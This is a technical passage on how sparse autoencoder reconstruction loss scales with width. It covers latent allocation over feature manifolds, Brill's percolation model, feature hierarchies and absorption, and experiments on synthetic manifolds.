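Brill's 2024 paper on neural scaling combined tiling with power-law frequencies. In this model, a network divides a fixed capacity among many separate manifolds, some of which matter for far more of the data than others. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* adapts the model to autoencoders by replacing capacity with latents and data manifolds with features.

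The adaptation needs the errors on different features to add up, so it keeps the assumptions of the one-latent case, with a subspace for each feature in place of a single direction. The derivation also assumes that frequencies follow $p_i \propto i^{-s}$, that the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the same $\beta$, and that training finds the best division of latents. The task is then to minimise

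$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $n_i$ is the number of latents on feature $i$.

At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. One more latent must therefore bring the same gain on every feature that has any. Treating $n_i$ as continuous, the gain is the derivative of the loss with its sign reversed, so for some constant $\mu$

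$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \mu, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-s/(1+\beta)}$$

Common features receive more latents than rare ones, but not in full proportion to their frequency, because each additional latent on the same feature helps less than the one before. With $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the most common feature occurs 32 times as often as the tenth and receives 27 times as many latents.

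For rare features the formula gives less than one latent. An autoencoder cannot use a fraction of a latent, so the list of discovered features ends near the rank where $n_i = 1$. That rank is $D(N)$, the number of features with at least one latent. Writing $\gamma = s/(1+\beta)$, the allocation is $n_i = (D/i)^{\gamma}$, and adding it up gives

$$N = D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

Taken literally, the formula $n^{-\beta}$ gives a feature with one latent a loss of 1, the same as a feature with none. In practice, the first latent probably reduces the loss most. Correcting the formula would change how many features an autoencoder of a given width discovers, but not the exponents.

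### Two regimes

The total loss has two parts, the remaining error on discovered features and the tail mass of the undiscovered ones. Substituting the allocation into the sum, and leaving out the constant in $p_i$, gives

$$L(N) \approx N D^{-s} + \frac{D^{-(s-1)}}{s-1}$$

Everything now depends on how $D$ grows with $N$, and this depends on whether $\gamma$ is below or above 1.

If $s - 1 < \beta$, then $\gamma < 1$ and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ keeps growing, approximately as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. It follows that

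$$D(N) \approx \frac{\beta - (s-1)}{1+\beta}\,N$$

The number of discovered features is then a fixed fraction of the width. For example, with $s = 1.18$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the autoencoder discovers about one feature for every five latents. Both parts of the loss fall as $N^{-(s-1)}$, so $a = s - 1$, as in the theory with one latent per feature.

If $\beta < s - 1$, then $\gamma > 1$ and the sum approaches a constant however many features there are. $D^{\gamma}$ is then proportional to $N$, so

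$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/s}, \qquad L(N) \propto N^{-\beta}$$

The tail mass also falls, but faster than $N^{-\beta}$, so the error on discovered manifolds soon makes up most of the loss, and the width exponent is $a = \beta$. Since $(1+\beta)/s$ is below 1, the number of features per latent shrinks towards zero as the autoencoder grows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call this regime pathological.

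If $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the number of features discovered grows as $N^{0.7}$, so an autoencoder ten times as wide discovers about five times as many. One with a million latents would discover about 7,500 features, and one with ten million about 38,000. At large widths, the ten most common features take up about 70% of the latents. This refinement achieves little, since ten times the width lowers the loss by only 11%.

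The change between regimes is gradual. If $s - 1$ and $\beta$ are equal, $D(N)$ grows roughly as $N/\ln N$, and the loss has a logarithmic factor too. With both exponents at 0.18, the slope of the loss at 131,072 latents would be only about 0.1. The slope approaches the smaller exponent as the width grows, but near the boundary between regimes a measured slope can be well below it.

### One manifold is enough

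Real features are unlikely to share a single $\beta$. Many may be simple directions, which one latent reconstructs completely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated the allocation for a list of features with $s = 1.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $s - 1$, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

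A short calculation shows why. Suppose the manifold has $n$ latents and the autoencoder has discovered $D$ ordinary features. A further latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, in units of the manifold's own frequency, while using it for the next ordinary feature lowers the loss by about $D^{-s}$. At the best division these gains are equal, so

$$D \approx \left(\frac{n^{1+\beta}}{\beta}\right)^{1/s}$$

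The exponent is again $(1+\beta)/s$, the same as if every feature were a manifold. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula gives 2.9 million features for 100 million latents, close to the simulation's result. Manifolds take over the latents slowly as width increases. About half of the latents would still represent ordinary features at a width of 2,000, and 11% would at a width of one million.

Any manifold with $\beta < s - 1$ would eventually take most of the latents, even if it is not the most common feature, although a rarer one would do so only at larger widths. Sharma and Kaplan found a similar effect in neural networks. When the data combined several independent manifolds and the loss was a sum over them, the manifold with the most dimensions set the exponent.

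The pathological regime requires the loss on the manifold to keep falling as latents are added. On spheres where the distance from the centre also varied, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath regard this as probably the strongest argument against the regime. Such a manifold takes up a fixed number of latents and then behaves like a few ordinary features.

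### The same exponent from different features

For large $N$, the theory gives a width exponent equal to the smaller of $s - 1$ and $\beta$. The loss curve alone does not show which of the two it is, and it gives little information about the larger one. Three different sets of features could account for GPT-4's exponent of 0.18 at 50 active latents. The counts in the table follow from the allocation formula, with the list ending where $n_i = 1$.

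| $s$ | $\beta$ | Width exponent $a$ | Features discovered by 1 million latents | Growth in features when $N$ grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 410,000 | 10 times |
| 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 18,000 | 6 times |
| 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2,300 | 3.9 times |

With the first set, a wider autoencoder mostly finds new features, while with the third, most of its extra latents subdivide features that a smaller autoencoder had already found. The number of features differs by a factor of about 180, although the loss falls at almost the same rate. Applying $a = s - 1$ to the third set would give $s = 1.18$, when the true value is 2.

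Separating these cases requires measuring $D(N)$ as well as the loss. This is simple on artificial data, where the experimenter chooses the features. For a language model, nobody has a known list of features to check the latents against. Counting active latents doesn't help, because a hundred latents on one manifold count as one feature.

Differences in magnitude again complicate the comparison. If the squared magnitude of features falls with rank as $i^{-t}$, then $s + t$ replaces $s$ in all these formulas, and the width exponent becomes the smaller of $s + t - 1$ and $\beta$.

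Manifolds could also help explain why GPT-4's exponent rises with the number of active latents $k$. Unlike the frequencies, $\beta$ might depend on $k$, because a larger $k$ allows more latents to be active on each manifold, which could move $c$ from 2 towards 4. If GPT-4's autoencoders were in the regime where $a = \beta$, the width exponent would then rise. This matches the direction of the measurements, but the published derivation treats $\beta$ as fixed, so it does not predict this rise. Enough active latents might also allow capture, after which further tiling would not improve reconstruction.

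### Brill's percolation argument

So far $s$ and $\beta$ have been free parameters. Brill tried to derive both from percolation theory by treating data as clusters of filled sites on a grid.

The grid represents all possible inputs, with one axis for each way they can vary. Brill assumes that a useful system has to behave differently in different contexts, as a language model does when it writes a sonnet or a computer program. Neighbouring inputs are connected if the same behaviour works for both, and a chain of connected inputs forms a cluster. Brill also assumes that the format of the input is unrelated to the structure of the task, and therefore places the connections at random.

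With few connections, all clusters are small. Above a critical density, one giant cluster spans the grid. Brill expects real datasets to lie near this threshold, because well below it each input has to be memorised separately, and well above it the giant cluster has too many dimensions to learn efficiently. This is a plausibility argument, and the model has no mechanism that pushes the density towards the critical value.

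At the threshold, a grid of six or more dimensions behaves like an endlessly branching tree. If we start at any point in a cluster and move outwards, each point leads on average to one further point. The probability of reaching $v$ points in total is proportional to $v^{-3/2}$. A cluster of $v$ points can be reached from $v$ starting points, so the number of clusters of size $v$ is proportional to $v^{-3/2}/v = v^{-5/2}$.

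In the same picture, a cluster's branches behave like random walks, so a branch has to be about $R^2$ steps long to cover a distance $R$. The number of points in the cluster is proportional to the square of the branch length, and therefore to $R^4$. So the cluster has a fractal dimension of 4, however many dimensions the grid has.

To obtain $s$, Brill ranks the clusters by size and finds that size falls as the inverse square of rank. Larger clusters matter for more inputs, so this gives $s = 2$. With $d = 4$ and a piecewise linear approximation, $\beta = 4/4 = 1$, which equals $s - 1$, so such a network would be exactly on the boundary between the two regimes.

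Brill's ranking step appears to contain a mistake. The rank of a cluster is the number of clusters at least as large, which is proportional to $v^{-3/2}$ when sizes are distributed as $v^{-5/2}$, so size falls as $\text{rank}^{-2/3}$. Brill's calculation instead uses the share of points in clusters of at least size $v$, which is proportional to $v^{-1/2}$, and so gets $\text{rank}^{-2}$. If $s$ were 2, the largest cluster would contain about 61% of all connected points, but at the threshold of a large, high-dimensional grid it contains a vanishing share.

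*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) presents the newest version of the model, which generates clusters by adding one point at a time. Each point starts a new cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its size. This process reproduces the $5/2$ law, and cluster size again falls as rank to the power $-2/3$.

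Brill's 2024 experiments could not have revealed the problem, because they grew each cluster from a starting point. This favours large clusters in a way that produces an inverse-square law ($s = 2$) among the 316 clusters in each dataset. Given that exponent, the experiments are a reasonable test of the allocation model. Brill used nearest-neighbour regression, a piecewise constant method with $\beta = 2/4 = 0.5$, and divided the training points between clusters according to the formula. Over 50 random datasets, the loss closely followed the predicted curve. Among 2,000 random allocations of 500 units of capacity, the best were close to the predicted optimum. But Brill set the allocation by hand, so the experiments do not show that a network or an autoencoder would find it through training.

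### Does the percolation exponent apply to autoencoders?

Even with Brill's value of $s = 2$, the predicted exponents are too large for most autoencoders. With one active latent per patch, four-dimensional clusters give $\beta = 0.5$ and a predicted width exponent of 0.5. With a linear approximation, they give $\beta = 1$ and a predicted width exponent close to 1, apart from logarithmic factors. Of the exponents measured with a floor, only the 0.49 for Llama-3.1 8B is close to either prediction, and it depends heavily on the choice of floor.

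With $s = 2/3$, as with any $s$ below 1, the theory requires a finite list of features. A finite list makes the log-log curve steepen with width, but measured curves flatten.

Brill's theory predicts a parameter exponent of 1 for language models, but a reanalysis of the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, found 0.35. Brill could attribute part of this mismatch to uncertainty about how a model's capacity relates to its size. If capacity grows with the width of the layers instead of the number of parameters, the prediction drops to 0.39. A similar adjustment is harder to justify for autoencoders because the theory counts latents directly.

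The clusters may also not correspond to the features in activations at all. Percolation clusters are sets of inputs, and each input belongs to only one, whereas the autoencoder theory treats an activation vector as a sum of many features. A trained network could also represent a four-dimensional cluster in some simpler form. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson say that the relation between the structure of data and that of activations is poorly understood.

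*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) proposes that some features identify the cluster an input belongs to and could be ordinary directions. Others give the input's position within its cluster and should generally need four dimensions. An autoencoder would then have to represent a mixture of simple features and manifolds, like the one in the simulation but with many manifolds. Brill notes that the prediction of four dimensions contrasts with the circular features researchers have found in language models.

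Brill expects large percolation clusters to contain subclusters with features of their own, because the clusters look similar at every scale. The allocation model instead treats each cluster as a single manifold, on which extra latents can only improve the approximation. If the subclusters do have their own features, some of the latents that the model counts as tiling the manifold would represent these more specific features.

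## Features arranged in hierarchies

Features can also be nested, with one occurring only where another does. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders on text embeddings and found latents for food, potatoes and hash browns. Texts that activate the hash-brown latent usually also activate the potato latent, and most texts that activate the potato latent also activate the food latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define the relation strictly, requiring a parent feature to be present whenever its child is.

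A hierarchy of features affects the theory of the width exponent in two ways. An autoencoder can merge a parent feature with its children, which breaks the assumption that each feature has its own latent. A child also cannot be more common than its parent, which constrains how quickly frequencies fall with rank, so $s$, which describes that fall, may no longer be a free parameter.

### Splitting and absorption

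Wider autoencoders often show feature splitting, in which separate latents for algebra, geometry and other branches replace a latent for a broad subject such as mathematics. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder that responds to words beginning with S but not to the word "short", for which a more specific latent fires instead. The specific latent's direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

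Training favours this because one merged latent can replace two active ones. Suppose the parent and child directions have length 1 and are at right angles. With a separate latent for each, an input that contains the child needs two active latents, whose activations sum to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same input exactly with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Merging therefore lowers an L1 penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty, merging frees one of the $k$ active latents for something else.

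Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on four artificial features with a four-latent autoencoder. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. They then made one feature (the child) occur only when another (the parent) did, without changing how often the child occurred. The parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) connects such patterns to partial minima of the training loss, where training can get stuck because changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss.

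Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved more generally that, with an L1 penalty, no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only while another is active. For two latents to be stable, each must vary enough while the other is off that mixing them would raise the loss. A "labrador" latent is always zero while the "dog" latent is off, so the pair is unstable at any angle between their directions. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no pair that violated the condition on text like the training data.

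The same pressure applies to features that are not nested. If two latents are active on one input, a third latent aligned with that input can replace both with a lower L1 penalty. Given enough latents, the optimum has one for each direction in which data points lie, so splitting continues far beyond the number of features. For example, 26 first letters and 1,000 topics make 1,026 features but 26,000 combinations. Splitting stops only when every remaining error is below a threshold set by the L1 penalty. At such widths, the loss depends on how data points cluster, and the ranking of features by frequency no longer determines how much the next latent reduces the loss.

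Merging can also go the other way, with children collapsing into a shared direction. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this is cheaper under a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent. If $c$ children are active at once and each differs from the shared direction by a squared error of $\alpha^2$, separate latents cost $c\lambda$, while one shared latent costs $\lambda + c\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

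$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 c}{c-1}$$

A strong penalty can thus hide distinctions between children even when the autoencoder has latents to spare.

### One, two or three latents for a family

The effect of merging on the loss depends on how many latents a family gets. Peng and colleagues consider a family with one parent, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog". Each input contains the parent and one child, both at strength 1, and the two children are equally common.

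| Latents for the family | Directions, before scaling to length 1 | Active latents per input | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

When the autoencoder has only one latent, it is a general "pet" latent. With two, the reconstruction is perfect, but no latent fires on all pets. With three, a general latent can return, but here it doesn't reduce the error further and adds a second active latent.

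The third latent becomes useful if the strengths of parent and child vary independently. If both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a merged latent for each pair leaves an average squared error of 1/12, an eighth of the family's total. Separate latents remove this error if the autoencoder can activate two at once. Peng and colleagues therefore expect parents that disappear at intermediate widths to return at larger ones, provided $k$ is large enough. They tested this on two embedding models.

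### The recovery theorem

Their theory assumes a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, with non-negative strengths. The directions must also be distinguishable, meaning that the length of any combination of up to $2K$ of them is at least a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the length of its coefficient vector. Two different sets of strengths, each with at most $K$ non-zero entries, therefore never produce the same activation vector.

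If the inputs contain enough combinations of features, the list is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must use at least $2K$ directions on some inputs. Peng and colleagues therefore call the listed features atomic.

A real autoencoder has fewer than $M$ latents and reconstructs only approximately. The recovery theorem covers this case under several conditions. The autoencoder may activate $K$ latents, the same as the number of features on each input, and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. No feature always accompanies another, and the strengths of the features on an input vary freely between 0 and 1. With $T(N)$ for the tail mass beyond rank $N$, the autoencoder then recovers every feature $i$ for which

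$$p_i \ge C\,T(N)$$

where $C$ depends on neither $N$ nor $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature, and that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs. As $N$ grows, the tail mass shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features.

The proof has four main steps:

1. A dictionary that keeps the $N$ most frequent features has a loss of at most $K\,T(N)$, so the trained autoencoder's loss is at most a constant times this. If feature $i$ is common enough compared with the tail, most inputs that contain it must have small errors.
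2. Take all inputs that contain one particular set of $K$ features. Because the strengths vary freely, these inputs fill a $K$-dimensional region. An autoencoder could in principle cover the region in patches, each with different latents. But nearby inputs must have similar activations, so within some small ball the same $K$ latents are active throughout. Those latents must span nearly the same subspace as the $K$ features.
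3. Compare all the well-reconstructed sets that contain feature $i$. For any other feature, at least one of these sets omits it, so $i$ is the only feature they all share. The matching groups of latents then also share exactly one latent, which points in nearly the same direction as $i$.
4. This latent belongs to a group exactly when the matching set contains $i$. It therefore fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature.

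With $p_i \propto i^{-s}$ and $s > 1$, the tail mass is proportional to $N^{-(s-1)}$. The condition becomes $i^{-s} \ge \text{constant} \times N^{-(s-1)}$, so the theorem guarantees recovery up to a rank proportional to

$$N^{(s-1)/s} = N^{1-1/s}$$

For $s = 1.18$ and $N = 131{,}072$, this is $131{,}072^{0.153}$, or about six features up to a constant factor. Ten times as many latents would raise it only to about nine. With $s = 2$ and $N = 131{,}072$, it would be 362.

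The value of the constant $C$ constructed in the proof exceeds $10^{190}$ when each input has eight features, so the theorem guarantees nothing at practical widths for a frequency law like this. The proof also covers any dictionary with a low enough loss, however odd its structure. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, trained autoencoders recovered far more features than the bound suggests.

The first step of the proof is more informative about scaling than the theorem. It bounds the loss by a constant times $N^{-(s-1)}$ without assuming that features lie at right angles or that their errors add up. If the postulate holds and the autoencoder has the right $k$, the width exponent is at least $s - 1$, so a measured exponent of 0.18 implies that $s$ is at most 1.18. This bound excludes the regime in which tiling slows the decrease in loss, because the postulate gives every feature a single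 direction. Peng and colleagues argue that curved structures, such as the circle of dates in a year, can arise from ordinary features whose activations are correlated.

### Families of fixed size

The theorem so far excludes hierarchies, because a parent always accompanies its child. Peng and colleagues extend it to families of one parent and two children. Each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child, and neither child is too rare within the family. An autoencoder with $N$ latents has room for about $N/3$ complete families. If $T$ now measures the summed frequency of all families beyond a given rank, the autoencoder recovers all three members of every family $i$ with

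$$p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor N/3 \rfloor)$$

Recovery here refers only to the inputs on which each latent fires. The latents' directions are no longer unique, because an autoencoder can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's latent and compensate by activating the parent's latent more strongly. This changes neither the reconstruction nor the inputs on which each latent fires.

Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary never keeps a child's latent alongside its parent's, but for a different objective. Dorrell's objective includes an L1 penalty, which is higher for two active latents than for one merged latent. Peng and colleagues minimise only squared error and allow as many active latents as there are features, so keeping parent and child separate adds no penalty. A TopK autoencoder with too small a $k$ is closer to Dorrell's case, because each extra active latent displaces another.

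Neither outcome changes the width exponent if all families are the same size. With family frequencies proportional to $i^{-s}$ and $g$ latents per family, the tail mass is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{N}{g}\right)^{-(s-1)} = g^{\,s-1} N^{-(s-1)}$$

For $s = 1.18$, the tail mass is 1.22 times as large when each family needs three latents as when it needs one, or 1.13 times as large if merging reduces the three to two. The log-log curve moves up or down, but its slope remains $s-1$. The slope would change only if the size of a family depended on its rank, as it does when broad features have many levels of descendants and narrow ones have few.

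### An illustration: a self-similar tree

A tree of features that repeats the same pattern at every level illustrates how a hierarchy could determine the exponent, though it is not a published model of the features in language models. The root feature is present on every input. Each feature has $b$ children, each child is present on a fraction $q$ of its parent's occurrences, and magnitude shrinks by a factor $r$ per level. All feature directions are at right angles to each other.

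At level $\ell$ below the root there are $b^\ell$ features, each with frequency $q^\ell$ and squared magnitude $r^{2\ell}$. If none of them has a latent, that level adds

$$b^\ell \cdot q^\ell \cdot r^{2\ell} = (b q r^2)^\ell$$

to the loss. As long as $bqr^2$ is below 1, the levels beyond $\ell$ add up to a constant times $(bqr^2)^\ell$. Covering everything down to level $\ell$ takes a number of latents proportional to $b^\ell$, so $\ell$ is approximately $\ln N / \ln b$. Substituting this into the loss gives

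$$L \propto N^{-a}, \qquad a = -\frac{\ln(b q r^2)}{\ln b}$$

A parent's latent can also include the average of its children's directions, as in the one-latent "pet" family. Including this average lowers the loss by the same factor at every level and leaves $a$ unchanged.

The formula is a special case of $a = s + t - 1$, with $s = -\ln q/\ln b$ and $t = -2\ln r/\ln b$. If each occurrence of a parent has exactly one of its children, then $q = 1/b$ and $s = 1$, whatever the number of children. If magnitude is also the same at every level ($r = 1$), then $a = 0$. Each level then contributes as much to the loss as the one above it, and the loss falls by a fixed amount each time the width grows by a factor of $b$. A positive exponent therefore requires magnitude to shrink from each level to the next ($r < 1$). With $b = 10$ and $r^2 = 0.66$, the exponent is 0.18, the same as for GPT-4 at 50 active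 latents.

Other trees with ten children per feature give the same value. The last column gives the average number of features present per input in the first six levels, including the root. These levels contain 111,111 features in total.

| Children of each feature | $q$ | $r^2$ | $s$ | $t$ | $a$ | Features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one present, equal magnitudes | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
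| Exactly one present, shrinking magnitudes | 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Often none present, equal magnitudes | 0.066 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Two present on average, shrinking magnitudes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 63 |

A perfectly regular tree would produce a curve on a log-log plot, with a slope that varies within each level. In the second row, the local slope is about 0.04 just after the autoencoder has covered a level and 0.57 just before it completes the next. Widths from 16,384 to 131,072 span less than one level, so a fit over that range could give a slope far from the average of 0.18. Real hierarchies are presumably less regular, which would smooth the curve.

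The last column suggests a link between the exponent and $k$. When exactly one child is present, each additional level adds one feature to each input. If activations combined 20 such trees, the first six levels would contribute 120 features to each input, more than an autoencoder with 50 active latents could represent separately. The limit on active latents would then flatten the loss curve most at small $k$, as it does for features outside a hierarchy.

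However, merging features into one latent weakens the argument that deeper trees need a larger $k$. If magnitudes are fixed at each level, a latent for a feature at the bottom of a tree can include the directions of all its ancestors, so one active latent per tree reconstructs all six levels exactly. Depth makes a larger $k$ necessary only if magnitudes vary from input to input, because merged latents then leave an error. Predicting how fast $a$ rises with $k$ would require specifying how magnitudes vary and how many trees each input combines.

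### Learning curves for hierarchical data

Published theories of hierarchical data derive scaling exponents in a similar way, but for scaling with the number of training examples. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial data generated by a grammar. The grammar starts from a label and uses production rules to replace each symbol with a group of lower-level symbols until only visible tokens remain. At one level, the frequencies of the rules follow a Zipf-like law with exponent $s$.

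The effect of $s$ depends on the task. When a network must identify the label, its error eventually falls with the number of examples $P$ as $P^{-(s-1)/s}$, which is Hutter's exponent. The hierarchy determines only how much data the network needs before this power law begins. When the network must predict the last token, the hierarchy sets the exponent and $s$ does not affect it. In one experiment, each further level of the grammar required 64 times as many examples and reduced the remaining loss to a quarter, so the predicted exponent is $\ln 4/\ln 64 = 1/3$. Transformers trained on this data approached the predicted slope whether the rules were equally common or differed greatly in frequency.

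Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, apply a related argument to real text. More data lets a model detect correlations between tokens that are further apart, and using this longer context lowers its loss. They measured two exponents, one for how quickly correlations fade with distance and one for how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with context length. They predicted how loss falls with data from these two exponents alone, without fitting any parameters. The prediction closely matched the loss of small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

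*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to the autoencoder's tail sum. In its setup, a learner has to recover hidden features that combine to determine a label. If squared strength falls with rank as $i^{-t}$, the $i$-th feature becomes detectable once the number of examples exceeds a multiple of $i^t$. The error is the summed squared strength of the features not yet detected, so for $t > 1$ it falls with the number of examples $n$ as $n^{-(t-1)/t}$. If the learner were limited to $N$ features instead of being limited by data, the same sum would fall as $N^{-(t-1)}$, which is the $s + t - 1$ formula for features that are always present.

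None of the three theories makes that replacement. They assume limited data and a learner with enough capacity for every feature, whereas the width exponent applies when data is ample and there are too few latents. They could help predict how many activation vectors an autoencoder needs for training, but they do not predict $a$. The grammar result is still a caution for theories of width, because it shows that the hierarchy alone can determine the exponent even when the parts of the data follow a Zipf-like law.

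## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses each feature's frequency and shape, and can then check which features a trained autoencoder has found. Researchers have used such data to measure how the loss on a single manifold falls as the number of latents grows, and to test whether autoencoders learn common features before rare ones.

### Loss curves on single spheres

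The allocation theory for manifolds depends on the loss on a single manifold with $n$ latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured this loss in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* by training ReLU autoencoders, with an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, on points from hollow spheres of radius 1. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension six to eight, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gives a tiling exponent $\beta$ of roughly 0.05.

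This is far below the geometric predictions, which for these dimensions are 0.25 to 0.33 from $2/d$ and 0.50 to 0.67 from $4/d$. Using a hundred times as many latents lowers the loss by 21% when $\beta = 0.05$, but would lower it by 68% if $\beta$ were 0.25.

The sparsity penalty could account for most of the gap. The loss in this theory is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. The penalty can't vanish, because rebuilding a point at distance 1 from the centre takes activations that sum to at least about 1, however many latents there are. The minimum loss is $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$, the same as for a single feature under an L1 penalty, which is 0.0975 here. Twelve latents can cover a sphere in six dimensions, with one pair for each axis. Their activations sum to about 2.0 on average, for a loss of about 0.19. Moving from this arrangement to infinitely fine tiling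 therefore only halves the loss, so the curve has to look flat on a log-log plot.

The measurement is compatible with $2/d$ if only the part of the loss above 0.0975 follows a power law, with an exponent of $2/6$. This is the natural prediction under an L1 penalty, because the sum of the activations exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the squared spacing of the latents. A total loss that fell from 0.132 at 100 latents to 0.105 at 10,000 would then have an average slope of 0.05, and both losses are within the possible range. The slope should also drop from about 0.09 at the start of the range to 0.02 at the end, but a single slope for the whole range can't show whether it does.

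The distinction matters because the constant part of the loss does not affect where the next latent helps most, so $s - 1$ should be compared with the exponent of the reducible part. If $s = 1.18$, most latents would go to common manifolds as the autoencoder grows when $\beta$ is 0.05, whereas the number of discovered features would grow at the same rate as the width when $\beta$ is 0.33.

### Spheres of varying radius

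A feature in a language model can vary in strength, which for a manifold means that points lie at different distances from the centre. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath repeated the experiment with distances between 0.5 and 2. The loss now levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or about twelve for a sphere in six dimensions. JumpReLU autoencoders, which they trained with a different sparsity penalty, levelled off at the same number of latents.

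This saturation is Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's strongest argument against harmful tiling. A thousand manifolds with twelve latents each would occupy 12,000 of an autoencoder's 131,072 latents, or less than a tenth. They also consider the varying radius more realistic, since earlier work had observed it in language models.

They don't explain why tiling stops, but the encoder may be the reason. On a hollow sphere, a ReLU latent can use a high threshold to fire only on a small patch, with larger weights to make up for what the threshold subtracts. If the same direction occurs at different strengths, the activation has to be proportional to the strength, and subtracting a fixed threshold breaks that proportionality. With a threshold of zero, the activation is proportional, but the latent fires on half of the sphere. One pair of such latents per axis reconstructs every point exactly.

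JumpReLU avoids the subtraction because a latent above its threshold keeps its full activation. But a latent that fires for points of length 0.5 at the centre of its patch also fires for points of length 2 up to at least 75° from that centre, so its patch can't be narrow at every radius.

If this explanation is right, the result may not hold for TopK autoencoders, including those used for the GPT-4 curve. TopK ranks latents against one another, and doubling an input's strength doubles all their scores and leaves the ranking unchanged (apart from the effect of offsets). A TopK latent can therefore be active only on a narrow patch at every radius. Whether it would be depends on $k$, because with enough active latents the pairs along the axes already give a perfect reconstruction.

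These experiments also use one manifold at a time, so no rare feature competes for the latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on sparse mixtures of eight kinds of manifold, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips. Manifolds shared latents when $k$ was small and few latents could be active, but the autoencoder divided single manifolds among too many latents when $k$ was large. A manifold with large coordinates would take up most of the autoencoder's capacity, and a small circle would look like noise, which fits the earlier point that squared magnitude counts as much as frequency. The experiments compared values of $k$, so they don't give a width exponent.

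### 150 manifolds with controlled dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues asked how the slope depends on the shape of the manifold. In language models, layers with a high intrinsic dimension also tend to be strongly curved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They therefore built 150 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and chose dimension and curvature independently. Each manifold is a flat $d$-dimensional sheet with random waves added:

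$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{h}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \cos(w_j^\top z + \phi_j), \qquad m = 256$$

Here $z$ is a random point in a $d$-dimensional cube, $U$ places the cube in the larger space, and each wave bends the sheet in a random direction $v_j$. The amplitude $h$ sets the curvature. The dimension $d$ ranged from 4 to 16 and $h$ from about 0.3 to 5, with $h = 0$ for 13 flat controls.

For every manifold, they trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ at five widths from 256 to 4,096. They used the same stopping rule at every width, which removes a weakness of the Gemma autoencoders. They estimated the width exponent as the slope of log error against log width, with no floor term in the fit.

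The regressions cover the 113 curved manifolds with $d \geq 7$. Near any point, a curved manifold bends away from its tangent plane in at most $d(d+1)/2$ further directions. For $d = 6$, the tangent plane and these directions together have at most 27 dimensions, so 32 active latents can span them and this kind of curvature doesn't limit the reconstruction. For $d = 7$, the maximum is 35, which is more than 32 latents can span.

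| Share of variance explained by | Width exponent | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

The flat controls had a normalised error below 0.00002, as expected, since a flat sheet of at most 16 dimensions needs no more than 16 active latents.

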